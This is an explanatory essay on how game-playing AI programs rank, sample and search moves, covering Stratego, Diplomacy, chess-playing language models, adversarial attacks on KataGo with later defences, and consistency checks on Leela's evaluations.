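The reference penalty may help during search, but the ranges with and without it overlap. Without the penalty for leaving the trained policy, the search does far worse than no search at all. Sokota and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to quirks of the network that other opponents don't share. Removing that penalty also leaves a penalty weight of only 0.002, so a lead of 0.01 in estimated value gives a move over 99%. The program then plays almost deterministically from noisy estimates, which probably explains some of the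 poor performance.

Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer knew the program wouldn't adapt to him, and he had three weeks and a bonus for each win, so the match also tested whether a top player could find a weakness. But twenty games against one person can't rule out that a trained opponent would find one.

The policy also won 50-game series without search in Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces per player, against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. The series against Niemeijer, who was ranked first, was close, at 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. A policy can therefore play long games well without search even when some information is hidden.

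### Moves the program never considers

A chess program can list every legal move, so a search can eventually reach one with a tiny prior. Listing every move is impossible in the board game Diplomacy, where players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. Each turn, every player secretly writes one order for each of their units. A move is the whole set of a player's orders, and a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible moves.

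*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2021) describes a program that samples moves from its policy and keeps the most probable ones as candidates. It estimates the value of the position after each combination of the players' candidates, computes an approximate equilibrium over the candidates, and trains the policy to predict that equilibrium. A strong move outside the candidates can't be played, and its training target is zero. A move with a probability of 0.01% would be missing from a sample of 1,000 about 90% of the time, and even if it appeared, the program could drop it in favor of more probable moves.

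Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which France is doing well unless Austria plays one of exactly two moves that would drive out a French unit. Picking Austria's move at random would find one of the two about once in a million tries.

Their remedy is based on the double-oracle method, which starts with a few moves, solves the game restricted to those moves, and then adds the best response to that solution. In the bluffing game, suppose Anna starts by never bluffing and Carl by always folding. The best response to Carl is to bluff every time, so the method adds bluffing. The best response to constant bluffing is to call, so it adds calling. The restricted game now includes every move, and solving it gives the 10% solution.

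Diplomacy has too many moves to find the exact best response, so the program, called DORA, looks near moves it already has:

1. It computes an equilibrium among the candidates from the policy.
2. It takes one of a player's most probable moves, picks a random place on the map, and gives new random orders to that player's units around it. It repeats this to build a pool of variations.
3. It finds the variation that does best against the other players' equilibrium strategies and adds it to the candidates if the improvement is large enough.
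4. It solves the game again, and repeats the process until nobody has a useful new move or it reaches a limit.

If an added move receives probability in the final equilibrium, the policy learns to propose it. Bakhtin and colleagues tested this in a two-player version, France against Austria. Programs trained without the method reached a rating of 927, those that drew the pool at random from all legal moves reached 956, and those that used local variations reached 1023 (each ±13). The method therefore helps mainly because it searches near good moves. It could still miss a strong move that differs from all the candidates in several distant places. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) later also reported that DORA needs this step to perform well.

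DORA scored an average of 78% against top human players of the two-player version, after a correction for luck. Opponents trained specifically to beat it did much better than people, as their win rates show:

| What the opponent learned | Against DORA | Against DORA with double oracle during play |
|---|---|---|
| New values and new move proposals | 90.5% | 85.8% |
| New values only | 65.7% | 60.5% |

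A program can therefore beat the best people and still be highly exploitable. Opponents that used DORA's move proposals won far less often, which suggests that many of DORA's weaknesses involve moves its policy rarely proposes. Adding candidate moves during play reduced the losses only a little.

With seven players, exploitability is a less useful standard because there may be several incompatible equilibria. One DORA agent playing against six copies of another, trained separately in the same way, scored between 3% and 8%, compared with the 14.3% expected if they were equally strong. Whether a set of orders should have a low probability can depend on the opponents, for example when an attack works only if an ally supports it.

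### Correcting for the moves left out

A program that searches only a sample of moves also has to avoid learning the accidents of the sample. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, adapted MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. Their version, Sampled MuZero, draws *K* moves from a proposal distribution and searches only those. In the theory behind it, the program multiplies each move's weight by

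$$\frac{\text{share of the } K \text{ draws}}{\text{proposal probability}}$$

so that moves drawn more often than expected don't gain an unfair advantage.

If the policy itself makes the proposals, this amounts to replacing each move's prior with its share of the draws. With 20 draws, a move with a prior of 0.1% is missing 98% of the time. In the other 2% of cases it usually appears once and gets a weight of 5%, which is enough for a search to try it quickly. The average weight is still 0.1%, but in any single search the move is either absent or easy to find. (Gumbel sampling also works from a limited set of candidates but never draws the same move twice.)

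Hubert and colleagues prove that the result approaches that of a search over all moves as *K* grows, but this can take a very large *K* when a strong move has a small proposal probability. If the full search would give 60% to a move with a proposal probability of 0.1%, their variance formula implies that estimating the 60% to within 6 percentage points takes about 100,000 draws. They report that Sampled MuZero still plays Go well when it samples a small fraction of the legal moves. This is good evidence that the policy usually proposes adequate moves, but playing strength doesn't show how often the sample leaves out the best one.

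### Language models that play chess

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If a move takes several tokens, its probability is the product

$$p(a) = \prod_i p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},\text{text so far})$$

Choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable move. Suppose a model writes a chess move as a piece and then a square. It gives the knight 40%, divided evenly among four squares, so each knight move has a probability of 10%. It gives the bishop 35%, and 90% of that goes to one square, so that bishop move has a probability of 31.5%. Choosing the most probable token first leads to a 10% knight move, even though the bishop move is more probable.

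The model can also give probability to illegal moves. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained a small chess model on games that included replies to check, but never trained it to predict those replies. In 8,313 new positions with the king in check, the model put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a model with the full training.

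Its ranking of the legal moves was much less affected. In positions with at least two legal replies, its most probable legal reply matched the one played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% for random choice. When Marosi and Antal added the missing training, the first million tokens moved about a third of the probability away from moves that ignored the check, but the ranking of the legal replies didn't change. A large share of probability on illegal moves is therefore weak evidence that a model ranks the legal ones badly. This isn't a direct test of coverage, because the reply played in the game isn't always strong.

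A program can discard the illegal moves and rescale the probabilities of the rest, as *CHSM8* (2026) does with a chess model that follows instructions about playing style. The paper also reports that discarding illegal moves during training backfired, because the model never learned to avoid them by itself. That result comes from one training run per setting.

Without such a filter, a model can lose the game by attempting illegal moves. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), the Game Arena on the data science site Kaggle gives models no list of legal moves, and a model loses after four failed attempts in one position. If a model put 48% of its probability on illegal moves in a position and drew each attempt independently, it would have about a 5% chance of losing this way.

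Giving a model a list of legal moves greatly reduces illegal answers. In *ChessArena* (2025), a chess-trained version of Qwen3-8B gave an illegal move 30.7% of the time without the list and 0.2% of the time with it. Some failures in such tests are formatting errors rather than chess errors. In one setting without the list, OpenAI's o3 gave an illegal move only 1.6% of the time, but 51.1% of its answers were in a format that the program couldn't read.

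These tests count the answers a model writes, so they measure probabilities only indirectly. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that half of the chess moves chosen by Llama3-70b were outside an engine's top ten, which doesn't show how much probability the better moves had. Drawing several answers reveals more, because a solution with a probability of 5% appears at least once in ten independent draws about 40% of the time, compared with 1% of the time for a solution with a probability of 0.1%. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) found that drawing ten answers per puzzle helped chess-trained language models more than an alternative prompting method did, while the alternative helped general-purpose models more. Some of the solutions that the chess-trained models missed on a single try must therefore have been probable enough to appear within ten.

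## From single moves to whole games

A game takes dozens of decisions, so a policy that is right nearly every time can still lose often. Suppose a program makes 40 decisions in a game, each with a 1% chance of a decisive error, meaning one that changes the result if the opponent plays well afterwards. The chance of at least one such error is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{40} = 33.1\%$$

To bring that down to 5%, the program would need an error rate of about 0.13% per decision.

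This calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every decision. Real errors cluster, because some positions are much harder than others. If a program errs at 10% of its decisions in one game out of ten and never in the other nine, its average error rate is still 1%, but only about 10% of its games contain an error. An opponent who steers toward difficult positions increases the share of games with an error. If that doubles the error rate to 2% at every decision, 55% of games contain an error.

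The puzzle results allow a rough estimate of how often Leela's policy, without search, would miss a position's only solution during a game. Miłosz and colleagues found that its top move was wrong in 2.95% of puzzle positions, and Feng and colleagues found that 4.3% of positions from ordinary games have a single solution. A game with 40 decisions would then contain 1.7 such positions on average, and the policy would get one wrong in about one game in 20. In about one game in 350, it would get one wrong and also give the solution less than 5% probability. Both estimates could be far off, because puzzle sets contain few quiet moves and a program can also go wrong in positions with several good moves.

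### Drifting into unfamiliar positions

A policy that imitates a stronger player may make more errors after its first one, because that error can lead to positions the stronger player would never have reached. Ross and Bagnell (2010) put a limit on the damage in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose that, in the positions the expert reaches, the imitator chooses a different action with an average probability of ε. If a task has *T* steps, each costing between 0 and 1, the total expected cost *J* satisfies

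$$J(\text{imitator}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The chance that the imitator departs from the expert at some point is at most *T*ε, the sum of the chances at each step. Once it departs, it may be in positions unlike any in its training, so it could incur the full penalty at every remaining step, for a total of at most *T*. Multiplying the two gives a bound of *T*²ε. With 40 steps and an ε of 1%, the bound allows an extra penalty of 16, while an imitator that recovered immediately from each error would incur at most 0.4 on average.

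Only the final result of a game counts, so the first half of the argument is enough. The imitator's result differs from the expert's in at most *T*ε of games, or 40% here, whether or not its errors are independent. But ε must be measured on positions that the expert reaches against the same opponent, not on puzzles.

Leela's policy learned from games played with search, but it reaches different positions when it plays without search. Miłosz and colleagues give this mismatch as one reason for retraining the policy on its own games. Retraining raised the policy's rating by at most about 17 points, so either the mismatch weakens the original policy only slightly or two thousand training steps were too few to correct it.

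### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

Those rating points are on the Elo scale, which converts a difference *D* between two players into the stronger player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

Equal players score 50%, a lead of 100 points corresponds to 64%, and a deficit of 258 points to 18%.

Miłosz and colleagues rated their retrained networks in a tournament where every network played its top move. Each retrained network also played 1,000 games against the original. The versions below are those described earlier, plus the network they trained only on puzzle solutions.

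| Version | Puzzles solved | Elo relative to original | Score against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 93.85% | 0 | |
| No rule | 94.06% | +10 | 50% |
| Entropy bonus | 94.90% | −6 | 49% |
| Reverse KL | 94.83% | +16 | 55% |
| Forward KL | 94.87% | +12 | 52% |
| Puzzle solutions only | 96.80% | −258 | 22% |

Training on puzzles alone nearly halved the number of failed puzzles but made the network much worse at chess. The test puzzles were not in the training set, so the network had not just memorized the answers.

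Miłosz and colleagues blame the use of a fixed set of outside positions instead of positions from the network's own games. The puzzle-trained network may already choose badly in ordinary positions, before it has made any mistake, so this isn't quite the drift that Ross and Bagnell describe. Puzzle solutions are usually forcing moves, so training may have taught it to play forcing moves where quiet ones are better. Checking its choices in ordinary game positions with an engine would test this.

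The self-play versions are weaker evidence that puzzle accuracy and playing strength can diverge. Their ratings are within about 22 points of each other, with a margin of error of about 8 points each, so there is little difference in strength for puzzle accuracy to predict. A clearer example is a network trained with an entropy bonus a hundred times as large. It still solved 83.1% of 10,000 puzzles but lost 933 of its 1,000 games against the original. Puzzles require only 2.3 decisions on average, so errors have much less chance to accumulate than in a game.

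### Ratings when the programs sample their moves

In a second tournament, Miłosz and colleagues had the networks sample their moves. The ratings spanned about 670 points, compared with about 30 when the networks played their top moves. In the next table, "plain" means sampling at temperature 1, and "adjusted" means lowering the temperature when the value estimate strongly favors one result. Each retrained network used the same setting in training and in the tournament, so the plain and adjusted columns show separately trained networks. The original network has the same weights in both columns.

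| Version | Elo, plain | Entropy, plain | Elo, adjusted | Entropy, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0 | 1.69 | 361 | 0.39 |
| No rule | 660 | 0.22 | 671 | 0.06 |
| Entropy bonus | 357 | 1.44 | 476 | 0.74 |
| Reverse KL | 585 | 1.52 | 657 | 0.28 |
| Forward KL | 501 | 1.56 | 602 | 0.33 |

Changing only the sampling temperature raised the original network's rating by 361 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the network at its new temperature would score about 89% against the same network at temperature 1, although both rank moves identically.

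As expected, more concentrated policies generally did better, but average entropy doesn't explain all of the differences. Among the plain versions, the network with the entropy bonus has slightly lower entropy than the two KL versions, but its rating is 144 to 228 points lower. It probably gives more of its remaining probability to bad moves, as the low probabilities it gives to solutions also suggest.

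In the earlier endgame example, the original network gives the only checkmate a probability of 68.7% and a harmless check 26.6%, so sampling misses the mate almost a third of the time. The check probably just delays the win. The remaining 4.7% is spread over 22 other moves. If only a fifth of that were on moves that give up the win, the risk would be about 1% per decision, the same rate that spoils a third of games over 40 decisions.

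The version trained without any rule had the highest rating in sampled play, even though it gives many hard puzzle solutions almost no probability. A high rating therefore doesn't show that a policy gives difficult solutions much probability. Positions like those in the hard puzzles may be too rare in ordinary games for missing their solutions to outweigh the benefit of sampling fewer bad moves.

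### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis define a champion as a player that wins from the normal starting position. A champion can know far less about the game than an expert, which plays well from any legal position. In five-heap Nim, the first player wins by taking the whole heap of 9, after which only 384 of the 3,840 positions can still occur. The first player can therefore win every game without knowing the right move in nine-tenths of the positions.

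Chess and Go programs have no such small set of positions, because no known first move restricts the opponent so severely. Self-play mostly produces positions that arise between similar players, and good results against similar opponents don't show how well a program plays in other positions. Zhou and Riis connect the attacks on Go programs to this lack of expert mastery. But these attacks start from an empty board, so a program that loses to them isn't a champion in the strict sense either, since it wins from the normal start only against opponents who play in familiar ways.

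### How attackers beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. They learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and their search predicted KataGo's replies by sampling from its policy.

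The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo used, a few uncaptured enemy stones can keep a large area from counting as territory. The attacker left such stones on the board, waited for KataGo to pass, and passed in reply. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's policy without search. The attack stopped working once KataGo searched with at least 32 simulations per move.

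The second attack still works when KataGo searches far more. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. This attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a smaller group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo used no search, 97.3% when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

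The attacker is otherwise a weak player. It lost to a novice on the research team and had a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 public games on KGS. People can use its method too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, which was based on KataGo.

These results show that the independence assumption can fail badly. KataGo errs rarely enough in ordinary games to beat the best human players, but the attacker can cause the same kind of error in almost every game.

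### Was it the policy, the value estimate or the search?

In the passing attack, both the policy and the value estimate failed. KataGo's policy passed and lost in 247 of 250 games that Wang and colleagues examined. After its last move before the pass, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. Search probably corrected this error quickly because two passes end the game, so searching only two moves ahead gives the true score instead of an estimate.

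The value estimate also failed in the ring attack. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. The policy's choice of moves failed too, since it lost every game without search. Wang and colleagues don't report how much probability the policy gave to the saving moves, so those moves could have ranked just below the ones it played or had almost no probability.

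To test the search, Wang and colleagues chose ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to win and had played a losing move after 1,600 simulations. They then gave it more time:

| Simulations | Positions with a correct move first |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Another test used five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using a million simulations per move. Even with a billion simulations, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

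A very low prior on the saving move probably doesn't explain those five failures. With a search constant of 1.5, a billion simulations would reach any move with a prior above about 0.004%, even if the program initially counted untried moves as certain losses and the favorites as certain wins. More likely, the search also rated the losing move as winning and so did not switch. To correct that rating, it had to follow the attacker's play far enough to reach the capture.

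The distance to the capture supports this explanation. The shortest line from KataGo's last winning chance to the capture averaged 6.4 moves in games where it used relatively little search, and 8.4 moves in games where it used 10 million simulations per move. An attacker seems to need a trap that takes longer to close in order to beat a deeper search. Low priors on the attacker's capturing moves could also have hidden the danger. Distinguishing this from bad value estimates would require the network's outputs at each step.

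The policy and the value estimate may share the same underlying error, because both depend on the layers that Wang and colleagues examined. They compared the network's internal numbers for two positions that differed by a single stone, only one of which contained a ring. The numbers were similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few places at layer 26. Later training against the attack changed the network in much the same places.

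### Defenses up to May 2024

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions, and later raised that share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against the new network at 32 simulations per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games at 4,096 simulations per move.

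*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defenses. One alternated attack and defense for nine rounds, training each new defender partly on games against the latest attacker. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board step by step, with a vision transformer, which can connect distant parts of the board directly.

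| Defender | Attacker | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Further-trained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Further-trained ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
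| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Further-trained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position makes the recapture illegal. According to Tseng and colleagues, the gift would not have helped KataGo even without that rule. The attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more.

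The defenses worked well against fixed attacks. After each round, the defender usually won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had just trained on, provided it searched a little. But training on one ring didn't prepare it for all rings. Later attackers varied the ring's size, its location and the stones inside it, changes that hardly matter to a human defender.

KataGo's developer had suggested that convolution causes the weakness, but the vision transformer result makes this unlikely. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training instead, because playing only against itself may do little to make a program explore such positions. That is plausible, but they didn't train a comparable program by another method. The defenses made some attacks harder. The separately trained attacker improved little at 4,096 simulations despite much more training, whereas the original attack on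 undefended KataGo had quickly begun to work against deeper searches.

### Warning signs without a known answer

In most positions, nobody can check a policy's move against an exact solution. A program can still look for signs of a possible mistake in its own outputs, such as a value estimate that favors a different move from the policy's. In 97.0% of Sandmann and colleagues' forgotten puzzles, the value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the policy's choice. The same was true in five of Miłosz and colleagues' six examples.

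The program has to evaluate the position after each candidate move to get this warning, because its estimate for the current position often misses the win too. In the puzzles that the original network got wrong and Miłosz and colleagues' forward and reverse KL training fixed, the original network's median estimate before the move was only 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, close to a draw. In a position with about 35 legal moves, the check takes about 35 extra evaluations.

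The 97.0% figure also doesn't measure false alarms, since the policy was wrong in every position in that set. Suppose a policy errs in 3% of positions, and disagreement flags 97% of those errors and 5% of the correct moves. Then only about 38% of the flagged moves are errors. Disagreement is also likely to miss errors that the policy and the value estimate share, as in the attacks on KataGo.

A second sign is that the program changes its choice when it searches longer. Leela's search of 800 nodes found the correct first move in 97.8% of the forgotten puzzles, so it changed the policy's choice in at least that many. In Wang and colleagues' ten Go positions, raising the search from 1,600 to 5,000 simulations led KataGo to a correct move in only two, and raising it to 500,000 did so in eight. A billion simulations didn't correct the move in any of the five hardest positions. An unchanged choice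 is therefore only weak evidence that a move is good, especially if an opponent may have prepared the position. These tests, too, used only positions with known errors, so they don't measure how often a longer search changes a good move.

A third approach is to compare evaluations that ought to match. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied four such checks to Leela with 400 search nodes per position. If a chess position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change its value. Exchanging the two sides' positions and the player to move shouldn't change the value either. If a player has only one legal move, the value should be the same before and after it. The value should also stay about the same after the program's recommended move, if that move is best.

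The table shows how often the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount, on the scale from −1 to 1.

| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

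When two positions have the same true value but their evaluations differ by 0.5, at least one evaluation must be wrong by 0.25 or more. The check doesn't show which one, or whether the error would lead the program to choose a bad move. Such errors sometimes do. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but when it evaluated the position after that move, it put the chance at 0%. The move was a blunder that allowed White to mate.

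Violations are much more common without search. With a single node, the evaluation changed by more than 0.5 after the recommended move in 3.2% of positions, compared with 0.03% at 400 nodes and less than 0.01% at 3,200. A program playing without search would average about 1.3 such jumps in 40 moves, if its positions resembled the master-game middlegames in this test. Many of these jumps may come from a bad estimate before a good move, so a jump doesn't necessarily mean a lost game.

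Random testing can also miss the worst cases. Fluri and colleagues searched for violations under rotation with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the positions with the largest differences. At 1,600 nodes, it found differences above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions it examined, compared with 0.05% of random positions.

An evaluation can pass these checks and still be wrong. A ring in Go is still a ring after rotation, so a network that misjudges rings may give the same wrong value in every orientation. Comparing evaluations from move to move would have exposed KataGo's error, but often only just before the capture, several moves after KataGo's last chance to win. AlphaGo's estimate was also late to change in its loss to Lee Sedol.

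Fluri and colleagues measured how often the checks fail, but they did not measure what share of a program's errors the checks reveal. Chess endgames with exact solutions would make that possible. Researchers could run the checks on every position, including those where the policy chooses correctly, and count the errors the checks flag and the false alarms. They could use the same positions to test whether disagreement between the policy and the value estimate, or a change of move under longer search, also reveals errors.
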